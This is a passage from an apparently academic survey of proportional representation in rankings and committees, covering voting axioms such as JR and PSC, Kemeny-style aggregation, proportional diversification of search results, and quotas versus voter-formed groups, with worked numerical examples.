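Suppose four voters each rank a different item first (a, b, c and d), and all rank x second. With two places, the committee must include x. Otherwise at least two voters would have neither of their top two items, even though they agree on x and are a large enough group to be entitled to a place. With four places, each voter alone is entitled to a place, so the committee must be a, b, c and d. No ranking can meet both requirements, because an item in its first two places is also in its first four. The argument uses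 only JR, so any stronger axiom of this type has the same problem.

Micha and Kizilkaya (2026), in *Proportional Representation for Almost-Solid Coalitions and the Proportional Veto Core for Rankings*, propose a weaker condition that some ranking always satisfies. For each r, Rank-Aligned PJR+ requires the first r items in the ranking to satisfy PJR+ only when voters approve their top r items. At stage r of their algorithm, each of the n voters receives 1/n of a credit and approves their top r items. An item can then enter the ranking if its approvers together have one credit, which is deducted from their balances.

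In the example, each voter has a quarter of a credit at stage 1, which is not enough for anyone's favourite. At stage 2, the four voters have two credits between them and all approve x, so x comes first. PSC requires x to come last, because each voter forms a solid coalition for their own favourite and the first four places must include all four favourites, so the two conditions are incompatible. Starting with x is better if most people read only two items, since it gives every voter one of their top two, but starting with the favourites gives every voter their first choice if people read four.

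### Coalitions that almost agree

PSC is fragile because a single voter breaks up a coalition by ranking one outside item above an item in the group's set. Micha and Kizilkaya therefore count the outside items that at least one member ranks this high. Under their robust version of PSC, a group large enough for ℓ places loses at most one guaranteed place for each such item, no matter how many members prefer it.

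Suppose 100 voters fill nine places, so a group needs more than ten voters for each place it claims. Forty-one voters rank a, b, c and d in that order above everything else except y, which 20 of them put first and 21 put last. Only those 21 form a solid coalition for the four items, so PSC guarantees them two of the four. Robust PSC guarantees three, because the 41 voters are enough for four places and y is the only outside item.

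The loss of one place per outside item is unavoidable. Suppose k + 1 voters rank k + 1 items in the same cyclic order, each starting with a different item. Together they deserve all k places on the committee. For any committee, let a be one of its items and let the group's set be all the other items. The only outside item is a, which one voter ranks first, and the committee contains exactly k − 1 items from the set. With any smaller deduction, the group would deserve more items from the set than the committee contains.

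Micha and Kizilkaya prove that deleting items from the bottom, with STV as the base rule, produces a ranking that satisfies robust PSC at every length. Checking whether an arbitrary ranking has this property is coNP-complete, so no fast general method is known. A stronger condition does have a fast check. It requires the guarantee to still hold when the end of the ranking is cut off and those items are removed from the ballots. For any single committee size, some committee always satisfies both robust PSC and Rank-PJR+, but the running time of the algorithm that finds one grows exponentially with the size.

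Robust PSC is also equivalent to a limit on disliked items, if one reverses all the ballots and the final ranking. Suppose two of five voters rank a and c above b and d, and the other three rank b and d above a and c. The ranking b, d, a, c puts the two items that 40% of voters like least in the first two places. Under this limit, either b or d may appear there, but the two voters can block them from taking both places.

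### Agreement on pairs of items

All these standards depend on which items are in each prefix of a ranking. Another approach is to compare the ranking with each ballot pair by pair. There are m(m − 1)/2 pairs among m items, and a ballot type with 30% of the weight should agree with the result on about 30% of these pairs.

The Kemeny rule, which minimises the total number of disagreements, does not do this. If more than half of the ballots are identical, it simply copies them. Lederer, Peters and Wąs (2024), in *The Squared Kemeny Rule for Averaging Rankings*, argue for minimising the total of the squared disagreements instead. Their example is a website that combines a ranking of hotels by price with one by user score. Suppose the two rankings disagree on d pairs, and price has weight w. If the result differs from the price ranking on x of these pairs, it differs from the score ranking on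 the other d − x, so the two rules minimise

Kemeny: w × x + (1 − w) × (d − x)

Squared Kemeny: w × x² + (1 − w) × (d − x)².

The first expression is a straight line, so its minimum is at one end, where the result is identical to one of the rankings. The second is smallest at x = (1 − w) × d. For six real hotels, the price and score rankings disagreed on ten pairs. With a weight of 70% on price, the result followed the price ranking on seven of those pairs and the score ranking on three.

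This proportionality is exact, apart from rounding, only for two rankings. *Proportional Representation in Rank Aggregation* (Lederer, 2025) gives an example with five items in which one ranking has 10% of the weight, so it should agree with the output on one of the ten pairs. Squared Kemeny instead selects the reverse of this ranking. Under Lederer's Proportional Sequential Borda rule, the output always agrees with each input ranking on at least its share of the pairs, rounded down. The rule gives each ranking a budget equal to its share. It then repeatedly adds the item with the highest Borda score, weighted by the remaining budgets, and reduces each ranking's budget according to its contribution to that score.

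Suppose 60% of the weight is on the ranking a b c d e and 40% is on d e a c b, which gives the two groups budgets of 6 and 4. Item a wins first place, which costs 4 because a is now ahead of four items. The larger group pays 3 and the smaller one pays 1, so both have 3 left, and the smaller group's favourite, d, comes second. The final ranking is a d b e c. It agrees with the larger group on seven pairs and with the smaller one on six, more than their proportional shares of six and four.

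A ranking can agree with each voter on a fair share of pairs and still be unfair at the top of the list. In another of Lederer's examples, six equally weighted rankings put a, b and c in different orders, but all end with d and then e. Pairwise proportionality requires agreement with each ranking on at least one of the ten pairs. All six place d above e, so even the ranking d e a b c meets the requirement. This ranking violates PSC because every voter prefers a, b and c to d, but d is ranked first. Conversely, a ranking that satisfies PSC at every length comes close to pairwise proportionality. If 40% of voters submit the same ranking of ten items, the bound of Aziz and colleagues guarantees them agreement on at least 15 of the 45 pairs, compared with a proportional share of 18.

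*Proportionality in Ranking Compression* (2026) applies both standards to summarising many rankings in a few, and adds a third standard for items. An item that often has a prominent position in the original rankings should have one proportionally often in the summary.

### The same inequality as a quota

Both quotas for groups of items and justifiable demand set minimums for every prefix. For the first r places, they require

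quota: number of items with label g ≥ L(r, g)

justifiable demand: average number of items that members of group g approve ≥ min(⌊αr⌋, λ).

A quota that reserves 25% of every prefix for a label, rounded down, gives that label the same minimums as proportional representation gives a group with 25% of the voters. Each must get at least one of the first four places, two of the first eight and three of the first twelve. The quota and representation conditions are identical if the voters form parties with identical ballots and no item has support from two parties. Each item's label is then the party that approves it, and all members of a party have the same number of approved items. The network-flow method for quotas could then find the most relevant ranking that meets every party's minimums.

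When ballots overlap, an item can count towards the demands of many groups at once, and a voter can belong to many groups. Overlap also makes both problems NP-hard in general.

On the right-hand side, a law or policy sets L(r, g), while α and λ come from the ballots. Suppose exactly 25% of voters have three approved items in common, and one of these voters withdraws approval from one of the three. The whole group now has only two approved items in common, and the voters who still approve all three make up slightly less than 25% of the electorate. Whichever group is counted, its claim in the top twelve is now two places instead of three, but a quota based on the items' labels would not change.

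## Diversified search results as an allocation of seats

Search engines also have to divide a list among groups of users when a query has several meanings. Someone who types "jaguar" may want the car, the animal or the guitar, and the engine usually can't tell which. Researchers call each meaning or intent an aspect of the query. Diversifying a list means including documents on several aspects.

### Covering every aspect or giving each its share

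In *Novelty and Diversity in Information Retrieval Evaluation*, Clarke, Kolla and colleagues (2008) discuss the query "UPS", which users may enter to find the United Parcel Service, an uninterruptible power supply or the University of Puget Sound. They rank two pages from the parcel company first, then an article on power supplies, then another page from the company, and finally the university. They justify this order by considering who is still reading at each position. The parcel company comes first because it probably has the most users. Once many of them have found their page and left, people who want a power supply may be the largest remaining group. The greedy procedure for justified representation (JR) is based on the same reasoning.

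Clarke and colleagues distinguish diversity, which deals with ambiguous queries, from novelty, which means avoiding repetition. Measures that score each document separately give a high rating to a list of identical copies of one relevant document. This matters in practice because more than 17% of the documents in one large collection of US government web pages were essentially duplicates of others.

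A diversified list can aim to cover every aspect at least once or to give each aspect its proportional share. In *Search Result Diversification with Guarantee of Topic Proportionality*, Sarwar, Addanki and colleagues (2020) say a primary goal of diversification is to give every user at least one relevant document near the top. In *Diversity by Proportionality*, Dang and Croft (2012) argue for proportional shares. If 90% of the documents for the query "java" are about the programming language and 10% are about the island, they prefer a list with nine documents about the language and one about the island to a list with five of each. Both lists cover both aspects, so the choice matters only if some users need more than one document.

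Voting theorists use "diversity" for coverage alone. Gawron and Faliszewski (2022), in *Using Multiwinner Voting to Search for Movies*, define a diverse committee as one in which as many voters as possible approve at least one member, which is the aim of the Chamberlin–Courant rule. They associate proportionality with proportional approval voting (PAV). But the terms are not settled in voting theory either. *What Voting Rules Actually Do* (2025) notes that researchers have described Chamberlin–Courant as both diverse and proportional.

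### Ten places for three Armstrongs

Dang and Croft treat each position in the list as a seat in parliament, each aspect as a party, and the popularity of the aspect as the party's votes. They fill the seats by the Sainte-Laguë method, which New Zealand uses in its elections. Each seat goes to the party with the highest quotient

v / (2s + 1),

where v is the party's votes and s is the number of seats it already has. The method therefore divides a party's votes by 1, 3, 5 and so on as it wins seats.

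Their simpler algorithm, PM-1, starts from the results of an ordinary search and an estimate of how relevant each document is to each aspect. It assigns every document to the aspect it suits best and sorts each aspect's documents by relevance. For each position, it then

1. calculates the quotient of every aspect,
2. chooses the aspect with the highest quotient,
3. puts that aspect's best remaining document in the position, and
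4. adds 1 to that aspect's s.

The D'Hondt method, which more than 40 countries use, has the quotient v/(s + 1) instead. Brill, Laslier and Skowron (2016), in *Multiwinner Approval Rules as Apportionment Methods*, prove that PAV gives the same result as D'Hondt if each voter approves exactly the candidates of one party. Sequential PAV does too, because a party's next seat adds v/(s + 1) to the PAV score. Similarly, Sainte-Laguë corresponds to a sequential Thiele rule with the weights 1, 1/3, 1/5 and so on.

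The earlier "Armstrong" query shows how the methods differ. Skowron and colleagues assume that 50% of users want Neil, 30% Lance and 20% Louis. The next table shows how the methods fill ten places, with the winning quotient in brackets. Ties go to the larger group.

| Position | Sainte-Laguë | Sequential PAV | Halving weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Neil (50) | Neil (50) | Neil (50) |
| 2 | Lance (30) | Lance (30) | Lance (30) |
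| 3 | Louis (20) | Neil (25) | Neil (25) |
| 4 | Neil (16.7) | Louis (20) | Louis (20) |
| 5 | Neil (10) | Neil (16.7) | Lance (15) |
| 6 | Lance (10) | Lance (15) | Neil (12.5) |
| 7 | Neil (7.1) | Neil (12.5) | Louis (10) |
| 8 | Louis (6.7) | Neil (10) | Lance (7.5) |
| 9 | Lance (6) | Lance (10) | Neil (6.3) |
| 10 | Neil (5.6) | Louis (10) | Louis (5) |
| Neil, Lance, Louis | 5, 3, 2 | 5, 3, 2 | 4, 3, 3 |

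Sainte-Laguë and sequential PAV both end with exactly proportional shares, but their top threes differ. Sainte-Laguë shows one document on each Armstrong, while sequential PAV shows two on Neil and one on Lance, leaving 20% of users with nothing. Both top threes meet every group's justifiable demand, because only Neil's group is large enough to claim one of three places. According to *Phragmén's and Thiele's election methods* (2016), small parties can win a seat more easily under Sainte-Laguë than under D'Hondt. Sweden makes the first seat harder to win by using 1.2 instead of 1 as the first divisor. In the Armstrong example, this would lower Louis's first quotient to 16.7, equal to Neil's second.

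Methods that help small parties can take seats from a large one. Brill and colleagues note that D'Hondt is the only method of this type that always gives a party at least its proportional share, rounded down. Suppose 58% of users want one aspect and six other aspects have 7% each. With ten places to fill, Sainte-Laguë gives the main aspect four, below its proportional share of 5.8, and each other aspect one. D'Hondt gives the main aspect eight places and leaves out four of the small aspects. The D'Hondt list satisfies extended justified representation (EJR), but the Sainte-Laguë list does not.

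### Documents about several aspects

A document can be relevant to several aspects, whereas a politician usually belongs to one party. PM-1 does not account for this difference, so Dang and Croft developed PM-2, which chooses documents and counts seats differently.

PM-2 still finds the aspect with the highest quotient, w. Write q(i) for the quotient of aspect i and P(d, i) for the estimated relevance of document d to it. PM-2 then chooses the document with the highest value of

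λ × q(w) × P(d, w) + (1 − λ) × sum over all other aspects i of q(i) × P(d, i).

If λ is 1, only relevance to the winning aspect counts. A lower λ favours documents that also suit other aspects, especially those with high quotients. PM-2 then divides the seat among the aspects according to the document's relevance to each:

s(i) increases by P(d, i) / sum over all aspects j of P(d, j).

The increases add up to 1, so each document still uses one seat in total.

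Suppose a document about Neil already has first place. The quotients are then 16.7 for Neil, 30 for Lance and 20 for Louis, so Lance wins second place. One candidate document is only about Lance, with relevance 0.8 to him. Another is an overview of famous Armstrongs, with relevance 0.6 to each of the three. With λ = 0.5, the Lance document scores 0.5 × 30 × 0.8 = 12, while the overview scores 20, with 9 from Lance and 11 from the other two combined. PM-2 chooses the overview unless λ is above about 0.79.

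Each Armstrong then receives a third of a seat, and the quotients become 13.6, 18 and 12. Lance wins again, because the overview counts as only a third of a document about him. Under a Thiele rule with Sainte-Laguë weights, the overview would count as a full document for everyone who approves it, and Neil and Lance would tie at 10. PM-2's division of seats is closer to Phragmén's rule, in which the approvers of an item share its load of 1. *Generalizations of Divisor Methods to Approval and Score Voting* (2017) adapts the Sainte-Laguë and D'Hondt seat formulas to approval ballots.

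### Why α-nDCG is a voting score

A widely used measure of diversity in search is a voting score as well. Clarke and colleagues divide what users may want into "nuggets", which are facts or other yes-or-no properties of a document, such as being a company's home page. A human assessor judges which documents contain each nugget. The gain from the document at position k is

G(k) = sum over the nuggets i in the document of (1 − α)^r(i),

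where r(i) is the number of higher-ranked documents that contain nugget i. The constant α is the probability that a document really contains a nugget when the assessor judges that it does. A user who has seen r such documents therefore still needs the nugget with probability (1 − α)^r.

Clarke and colleagues illustrate the formula with newspaper articles about a cruise line and six questions a reader may have, using α = 0.5. The first article answers two of the questions and has a gain of 2. The second only repeats one of those answers and has a gain of 1/2, and the third repeats the same answer and has a gain of 1/4.

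To see the connection to voting, add up the gains of the first K documents. Suppose x(i) of them contain nugget i. The first of these contributes 1, the next 1 − α, the next (1 − α)², and so on. Collecting the terms nugget by nugget gives

G(1) + … + G(K) = sum over all nuggets i of [1 + (1 − α) + … + (1 − α)^(x(i) − 1)].

This is a Thiele score in which every nugget is a voter who approves the documents that contain it, and the weights form a geometric sequence with ratio 1 − α. To give an aspect more influence, one can multiply its bracketed term by its popularity, which is the same as adding voters with identical ballots.

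| α | Weights | Voting rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 1, 1, … | Approval voting |
| 0.5 | 1, 1/2, 1/4, … | Halving weights |
| 1 | 1, 0, 0, … | Chamberlin–Courant, or pure coverage |

The full measure, α-nDCG, also discounts each gain by position and divides the total by that of an ideal list. The discount makes the score depend on the order of the documents as well as on which ones are included. However, a greedy procedure chooses the same documents with or without the discount, because the discount at any given position is the same for every candidate. Clarke and colleagues use this procedure to approximate the ideal list, so their ideal is the ranking from a sequential Thiele rule, the one that Skowron and colleagues call the p-geometric rule, with p = 1/(1 − α).

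They use an approximation because finding the exact ideal is NP-hard. Like Skowron and colleagues' proof about justifiable demand, their proof uses the vertex cover problem, but in theirs the documents are the points of the network and the nuggets are its links.

The correspondence also shows that α must be at least 0.5 to protect minorities under JR, because geometric weights satisfy JR exactly when each is at most half of the one before. Clarke and colleagues suggest α = 0.36 for one test collection, because 36% of the documents that an automatic check flagged actually contained the answer. Suppose 72 users share six places, and 20 users want each of three aspects while 12 want a fourth. Those 12 users are just enough (72/6) to claim a place under JR. With α = 0.36, a second document for a large aspect adds 20 × 0.64 = 12.8, more than the 12 from a first document for the small aspect, so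 the small aspect gets no place. With α = 0.5, the second document adds only 10, so the small aspect gets a place.

The value of α can also change which search methods look good. Clarke and colleagues tested two versions of pseudo-relevance feedback, which uses the top results of a first search to refine the query. Both improved the results when α was 0, but neither produced a measurable improvement when α was 0.5.

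### The 2012 experiment

Dang and Croft tested their algorithms on 98 queries from the 2009 and 2010 rounds of TREC, a series of shared evaluations for search systems. They searched about 50 million English web pages and re-ordered the top 50 results for each query. One comparison method, MMR, avoids documents similar to those already chosen but uses no information about aspects. Another method, xQuAD, which was among the best at the time, gives an aspect less weight as more documents about it are chosen.

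| Method | Proportionality, all queries | α-nDCG, 2009 queries | α-nDCG, 2010 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original order | 0.401 | 0.298 | 0.324 |
| MMR | 0.402 | 0.296 | 0.335 |
| xQuAD | 0.453 | 0.330 | 0.407 |
| PM-1 | 0.446 | 0.308 | 0.432 |
| PM-2 | 0.477 | 0.347 | 0.455 |

Dang and Croft devised the proportionality score by adapting an index that political scientists use for parliaments. Their score penalises only irrelevant documents and aspects with too few documents. It does not penalise aspects with too many, because a document about two aspects can add to one without taking anything from the other.

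These results used aspects that TREC's assessors had identified. When Dang and Croft took the aspects from a commercial search engine's query suggestions instead, PM-2 still scored 0.437 on the 2010 queries. The best TREC entry had scored 0.418, although it started from different search results.

Dang and Croft conclude that aiming for proportionality also minimises repetition. But TREC had no data on how popular each aspect was, so their tests gave every aspect of a query equal votes. With equal votes, Sainte-Laguë gives every aspect one document before it gives any aspect a second, so proportionality and coverage require nearly the same list. The experiment therefore shows that the algorithm worked well, but not that a list split nine to one is better than a list split five to five.

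Dang and Croft also ran a test on 77 queries with unequal votes, based on how often groups of reworded queries occurred. PM-1 had the highest α-nDCG (0.294), followed by PM-2 (0.283), while xQuAD scored slightly below the original order. Many of these automatically generated aspects were unclear or did not match the assessors' aspects, so this test provides little evidence about proportionality either.

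PM-2 also depends on the original search. If an aspect wins a place but the original results contain no documents relevant to it, PM-2 fills the place with an irrelevant one. PM-2 raised α-nDCG for 28% of the 39 queries whose original results covered less than half of the aspects, and lowered it for 36%. Among the 32 queries with at least three quarters of the aspects covered, it raised the score for 75% and lowered it for 22%.

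Sarwar and colleagues object that PM-2 does not guarantee proportionality and may omit less popular aspects. They instead look for the most relevant set of documents that covers every aspect and gives each one close to its share. If ten of 100 retrieved documents are about baseball, a list of 20 should include about two. They solve a linear programme that allows fractions of documents, then round the fractions at random. The resulting list meets the shares only in expectation, as with the lotteries over rankings described earlier. Their method scored 5.5% higher than PM-2 on α-nDCG when the statistical model LDA identified the aspects. A version that orders the selected documents with PM-2 gained 3.2% when the aspects were individual terms.

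### Documents or users as the electorate

Dang and Croft define the popularity of an aspect as the percentage of retrieved documents that cover it, and Sarwar and colleagues also estimate it from documents. In both cases, the documents are the voters. Dang and Croft describe their goal as "a representative sample of the larger set of ranked documents". Skowron and colleagues instead want the outcome to represent people, so they weight each person named Armstrong by the share of users looking for him.

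The two electorates can produce very different lists. Suppose 70% of the documents on "Armstrong" are about Louis, 20% are about Neil and 10% are about Lance. Sainte-Laguë gives Louis seven of the ten places, Neil two and Lance one. If half of the users want Neil, they get two places, although EJR entitles them to five. Counting documents also lets anyone add votes by publishing more pages, and duplicates count as extra votes even though they add no information.

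Document counts are easy to obtain, so they may be a good choice when an engine has no data on its users. Clarke and colleagues write that setting meaningful weights requires knowing users' preferences, either by asking users or by observing their behaviour. Without this knowledge, they treat all nuggets as equally likely to matter, which creates another electorate, in which each nugget has one vote. They warn that an obscure meaning of a query may then have too much influence if it has many nuggets.

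Gawron and Faliszewski use real people as voters in a film search engine. Someone enters a film they like, and the voters are the MovieLens users who gave that film at least four stars. Each voter approves the other films they rated that highly. The system selects a committee of films, giving each voter's successive approved films in the committee the weights 1, 1/2^p, 1/3^p and so on. Setting p = 0 gives the most closely related films, p = 1 gives PAV, and higher values approach Chamberlin–Courant and produce a broader selection.

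Even with real voters, approvals may not measure relevance to the query. When the query was the parody *Hot Shots!*, approval voting selected *The Matrix*, *Back to the Future*, *Fight Club*, *Pulp Fiction* and the first *Lord of the Rings* film, all popular with almost everyone. Gawron and Faliszewski therefore give more weight to films that are unusually popular among the voters for that query. They want diverse results because users may not yet know what they want to watch, whereas in the "Armstrong" example each user knows which Armstrong they want but the search engine does not.

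Boehmer, Dong and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting with Candidate Qualities* that the voters in a search problem could stand for perspectives or information needs, with a document's relevance as a separate quality score. The voting rules work with any of these electorates, but their guarantees apply only to the chosen voters.

### Voting rules for fair ranking

Diversification algorithms can also divide a list among groups of authors instead of meanings. McDonald, Macdonald and Ounis take this approach in *Search Results Diversification for Effective Fair Ranking in Academic Search* to keep certain sources from dominating the results. For example, if PM-1 treats women and men as two parties with equal votes, each group gets at least half of every prefix, rounded down, as long as it has enough documents. This is a quota of the kind described earlier, and readers'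 preferences affect only which document fills each place.

*Proportionality and Fairness in Voting and Ranking Systems* (Mehra, 2023), a master's thesis at the University of Waterloo, treats fair ranking in general as a voting problem and solves it with proportional voting rules. In Mehra's experiments, these rules often matched or outperformed existing methods on combined measures of fairness and relevance. Mehra reports a 21% improvement in *Kanav Mehra Resume* and adds that the algorithm can handle several protected attributes at once. The results suggest that voting rules are practical for fair ranking, but the size of the improvement is less certain, because Rampisela and colleagues found that averaging fairness and relevance can favour the wrong system.

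## Groups fixed in advance and groups formed by agreement

A quota protects groups that someone labelled beforehand, while justified representation (JR) protects any large enough group of voters who approve a common item. Suppose 100 voters together choose four of seven items. Seventy-five approve x1 to x5, and the other 25 approve y1 and y2. Women made x1, x3 and y1, and men made the other four.

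| Committee | Women and men | Items for the 75 and for the 25 | Gender parity | JR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1, x2, x3, x4 | 2 and 2 | 4 and 0 | yes | no |
| x2, x4, x5, y2 | 0 and 4 | 3 and 1 | no | yes |
| x1, x2, x4, y1 | 2 and 2 | 3 and 1 | yes | yes |

The JR threshold is 100/4 = 25 voters, so the smaller bloc is entitled to one place, but the committee x1, x2, x3, x4 gives it none. The all-male committee divides the places between the blocs in exact proportion to their voters. Of the 35 possible committees, 18 have gender parity, 20 split the places 3 to 1, and nine do both, so a system that checks only one requirement will meet the other only by chance.

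### The case for groups formed by agreement

Revel and colleagues prefer JR to methods based on demographic groups for ranking online comments, partly for practical reasons. JR needs only likes or upvotes, while demographic methods need labels that privacy rules and other laws often make hard for a platform to collect or infer. Inferred labels also contain errors.

The relevant groups also change with the subject. Revel and colleagues compare an article about New York City's budget with one about a basketball game between the Celtics and the Knicks. If the groups were fixed, someone would have to decide which divisions matter for each article, whereas with JR the approvals under each article determine the groups.

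Another argument concerns intersectionality, the way that attributes such as race and gender combine. If two of four places must go to women and two to black candidates, choosing two white women and two black men meets both quotas but gives black women no places. The usual remedy is to protect combinations of attributes as well. With five yes-or-no attributes, each can be yes, no or left unspecified, which gives 3⁵ − 1 = 242 subgroups after excluding the whole population, where every attribute is unspecified. The same count for ten attributes is 59,048.

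Each person belongs to 31 of the 242 subgroups, and the subgroups that fix all five attributes each contain about 3% of people on average. Revel and colleagues doubt that such narrow categories always correspond to meaningful groups. Their example is Jewish white men aged 18 to 35 who have a bachelor's degree and live in a rural area. Under JR, any group, including this one, has a claim to representation if it is large enough and its members all approve the same comment.

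Targets for several attributes can also be impossible to meet at the same time. *Multi-Attribute Proportional Representation* (2015) describes a department that wants a committee of four with the right mix of gender, age, research area and affiliation. The best available committees either have too many men or have two external members instead of three. By contrast, there is always a committee that satisfies JR, however many groups the voters form.

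*Proportionally Fair Clustering* (2019) applies a similar idea in machine learning to placing k centres, such as clinics, among n people. Any n/k people have a justified complaint if another location would suit all of them better than the existing centres. Suppose there are three clinics, two compact villages near each other with a third of the people each, and a distant region where the remaining third are scattered. Minimising total travel may put two clinics in the region and make the villages share one, although each village has enough people to deserve its own. *Proportionally Fair Clustering* points out that where people live may follow racial lines, in which case the guarantee protects a racial group without anyone recording race. It does so only if the group's members live close together.

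A committee can satisfy JR without including the item that an agreement group agrees on. Suppose 24 voters choose four items and form four blocs of six, each with its own favourite. One member of each bloc also approves another item, e. A committee of e and three items that nobody approves satisfies JR, because it leaves only five unrepresented voters in each bloc, one short of the threshold of six. Chingoma, Grossi and colleagues (2026), in *Diverse Representation in Approval-Based Committee Voting*, use a similar example to argue for stricter versions. Semi-strong JR requires that every member of a large enough agreement group approve something in the committee. Strong JR requires the committee to include an item that all of them approve. Choosing the four favourites satisfies both.

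In some elections, no committee can satisfy either version. For example, if 12 voters are filling three places and four items each have four approvers, all four items may need a place. Satisfying as many groups as possible is NP-hard for both versions, but in experiments Chingoma and colleagues often found committees that satisfied semi-strong JR completely. They also reject the idea that larger groups should always get more places. If the aim is to show the range of opinion, a 2 to 2 split in the test case is as good as 3 to 1.

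### Prejudiced ballots

A ballot does not record why a voter approves an item, so a stronger guarantee to voters can leave less room to correct their prejudice. Suppose all voters in the test case have the tastes described above but refuse to approve anything made by a woman. The larger bloc then approves only x2, x4 and x5, and the smaller bloc only y2. Extended justified representation (EJR) permits only one committee, x2, x4, x5 and y2, which has no items by women. The weaker JR still permits but does not require x1, x2, x3 and y2, which has two items by women and matches the voters' real tastes.

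*Subset Selection Based On Multiple Rankings in the Presence of Bias* (Boehmer, Celis and colleagues, 2023) cites evidence of such prejudice among experienced evaluators. Admissions committee members ranked white medical students above African American students with identical qualifications, and university faculty rated male job applicants as more qualified than female ones. A former résumé-screening tool at Amazon was also biased against women.

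A quota can sometimes correct for biased evaluations. In Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan's model, evaluators multiply the true value of every candidate from a disadvantaged group by the same factor. Suppose two men are worth 0.9 and 0.8, two women are worth 0.85 and 0.7, and the factor is 0.8. The women then appear to be worth 0.68 and 0.56, so evaluators selecting two people choose both men, whose true values total 1.7. If they must include one woman, they choose the best man and the best woman, for a total of 1.75, the highest possible. The quota works because the factor does not change the order of the women. The quota also has to be the right size, because requiring two women would lower the total to 1.55.

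Boehmer and colleagues extend this idea to committees that voters choose by ranking the candidates. They assume that the unbiased rankings are independent draws from the same distribution, and that bias then distorts them in a controlled way. With enough voters, a suitable quota leads to a committee close to the best one by the unbiased rankings. The number of voters needed depends on the voting rule. It grows polynomially with the number of candidates under the Borda count, which uses the whole ranking, but exponentially under a rule that counts only first choices, because a first choice contains little information about which members of the disadvantaged group are best.

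These results depend on the assumptions about bias. Without any such assumptions, no algorithm can guarantee even a small fraction of the best possible quality. The ballots alone also cannot establish that prejudice explains a group's low support, since unprejudiced voters who prefer other candidates might submit the same ballots.

Relevance scores have the same problem because they are averages over users. Singh and Joachims acknowledge that the women's slightly lower relevance in their job example might come from 3% of employers being biased against women, but they do not try to solve this. Unlike equal exposure, exposure by merit would pass any such bias on to the ranking.

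### Minorities that do not agree

People can share a language, a disability or a place of residence and still want different things. Suppose that 12 of the 25 voters in the smaller bloc approve only y1, and the other 13 approve only y2. Neither group reaches the threshold of 25, so choosing x1, x2, x3 and x4 now satisfies JR, EJR and even the core, although a quarter of the voters approve none of them.

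Relia protects such voters by also fixing the groups of voters in advance. Each population, such as the residents of a state, has its own winning committee, and the final committee must include a minimum number of each population's winners. In Relia's example, four voters choose two candidates from two men, c1 and c2, and two women, c3 and c4. Three Californians rank c1, c2, c3, c4, and one voter from Illinois ranks c4, c2, c3, c1. The Borda scores of c1 to c4 are 9, 8, 4 and 3. California's winners are c1 and c2, and Illinois's are c4 and c2. The committee must include both genders and at least one of each state's winners.

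| Committee | Borda score | Both genders | A winner from each state |
|---|---|---|---|
| c1, c2 | 17 | no | yes |
| c1, c3 | 13 | yes | no |
| c2, c3 | 12 | yes | yes |
| c1, c4 | 12 | yes | yes |

The two requirements lower the best score from 17 to 12 and leave very different committees tied. Relia selects c2 and c3, who are every voter's second and third choices, whereas c1 and c4 would give every voter their first choice.

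The voter from Illinois is a quarter of the electorate, but under the Hare quota a group needs half to claim one of two places. The voter has a claim only because Illinois is a state. Relia compares this to the United Nations General Assembly, where every member country has a seat regardless of its population. Fixed populations protect small or divided groups, but someone has to decide which populations count. Even then, a single place for the divided bloc in the test case could go to either y1 or y2, and about half of the bloc would still be unrepresented.

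### Groups that the law names

Laws against discrimination list the attributes they cover. Singh and Joachims mention sex, race, age, disability, colour, creed, national origin and religion. Research on fair ranking usually takes its groups from such laws (Pelegrina and Pelissari, 2026, *A fairness-aware extension of Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis for ranking*). A common requirement is that each group's share of the top k places match its share of the population. A committee can satisfy JR without meeting such a requirement, as the all-male committee in the test case shows.

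American voting law names a group and also asks whether its members agree. Section 2 of the Voting Rights Act prohibits electoral practices that give voters less opportunity to elect the representatives they want because of race or colour. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Redistricting* (2026) summarises the three conditions that the Supreme Court set in 1986 for challenges to a map of electoral districts:

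- The minority must be large and geographically compact enough to form a majority in a district.
- It must be politically cohesive.
- The white majority must vote as a bloc and so usually defeat the minority's preferred candidate.

These conditions resemble JR with the Droop quota, apart from the racial label and the geography. When there is only one place to fill, that quota means a group deserves it if the group is a majority and agrees on a candidate. The third condition establishes that the group is currently unrepresented.

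The U.S. Supreme Court's *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026) made such challenges much harder to win. To comply with Section 2, Louisiana had created a second majority-black district among its six, and the Court held that this was an unconstitutional racial gerrymander. Challengers must now show racial bloc voting that party affiliation cannot explain. They also need an alternative map that meets the state's political goals without using race as a criterion, and evidence that strongly suggests intentional discrimination. In her dissent, Justice Elena Kagan argued that the majority had left Section 2 without effect.

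Under Section 2, the reason for a group's agreement now matters, which it does not under JR. If black voters in an area agree because nearly all of them support the same party, they are still a cohesive group under JR, but their agreement no longer supports a Section 2 claim. The decision also shows that a legal system may restrict the use of labels in one area while requiring it in another. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress could respond with race-neutral standards for drawing districts. Proportional voting rules are race-neutral in this sense because they use only the ballots.

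### Rights of items and claims of voters

Defenders of a quota and defenders of JR may disagree about who can complain of an unfair result. Singh and Joachims give rights to the items, whereas diversified ranking serves only the user. In proportional voting, the claims belong to the voters, and no candidate has a right to a place. If a committee in the test case includes x2 instead of x1, the woman who made x1 may have a complaint, but no voter does, because the same 75 people approve both.

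Singh and Joachims give three examples of unfair rankings, and only the case for fairness on the job site is based solely on the interests of the people being ranked. In an image search for "CEO", users may treat the results as a sample of real chief executives, so a page that shows too many men can mislead them. The third example, giving speakers fair access to willing listeners, serves both sides. These different reasons for fairness can require different results. If women were 30% of chief executives, an accurate page would show 30% women, while equal exposure for women and men as groups would require half. JR would not set a share for women, because it depends on which images the users want.

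The same method can serve the interests of different parties. Boehmer and colleagues, for example, use the labels of items to serve voters better, by applying a quota to find the committee that voters would have chosen without bias.

### When the two requirements coincide

If the 75 voters in the test case instead approve exactly the items by men, and the 25 approve exactly the items by women, this is the earlier case of parties with identical ballots, which Lackner and Skowron call a party-list profile. A quota of three men and one woman is then the same requirement as EJR.

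The quota must also match the number of voters in each group. *Multiwinner Voting with Fairness Constraints* includes a model that does this using the fraction of voters who belong to, or prefer, each group of candidates. The two fractions can differ. If half the voters are women but only 25% of all voters prefer the items by women, two of the same four places should go to such items by the first measure and one by the second.

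The two requirements conflict when the labels match the voters' preferences but the quotas do not match the sizes of the blocs. In the changed test case, gender parity requires a 2 to 2 split and EJR requires 3 to 1, so no committee of four can meet both. In the original test case, nine committees meet both, because each bloc approves items by both women and men. The two aims are therefore easier to combine when voters' preferences do not follow the labels.

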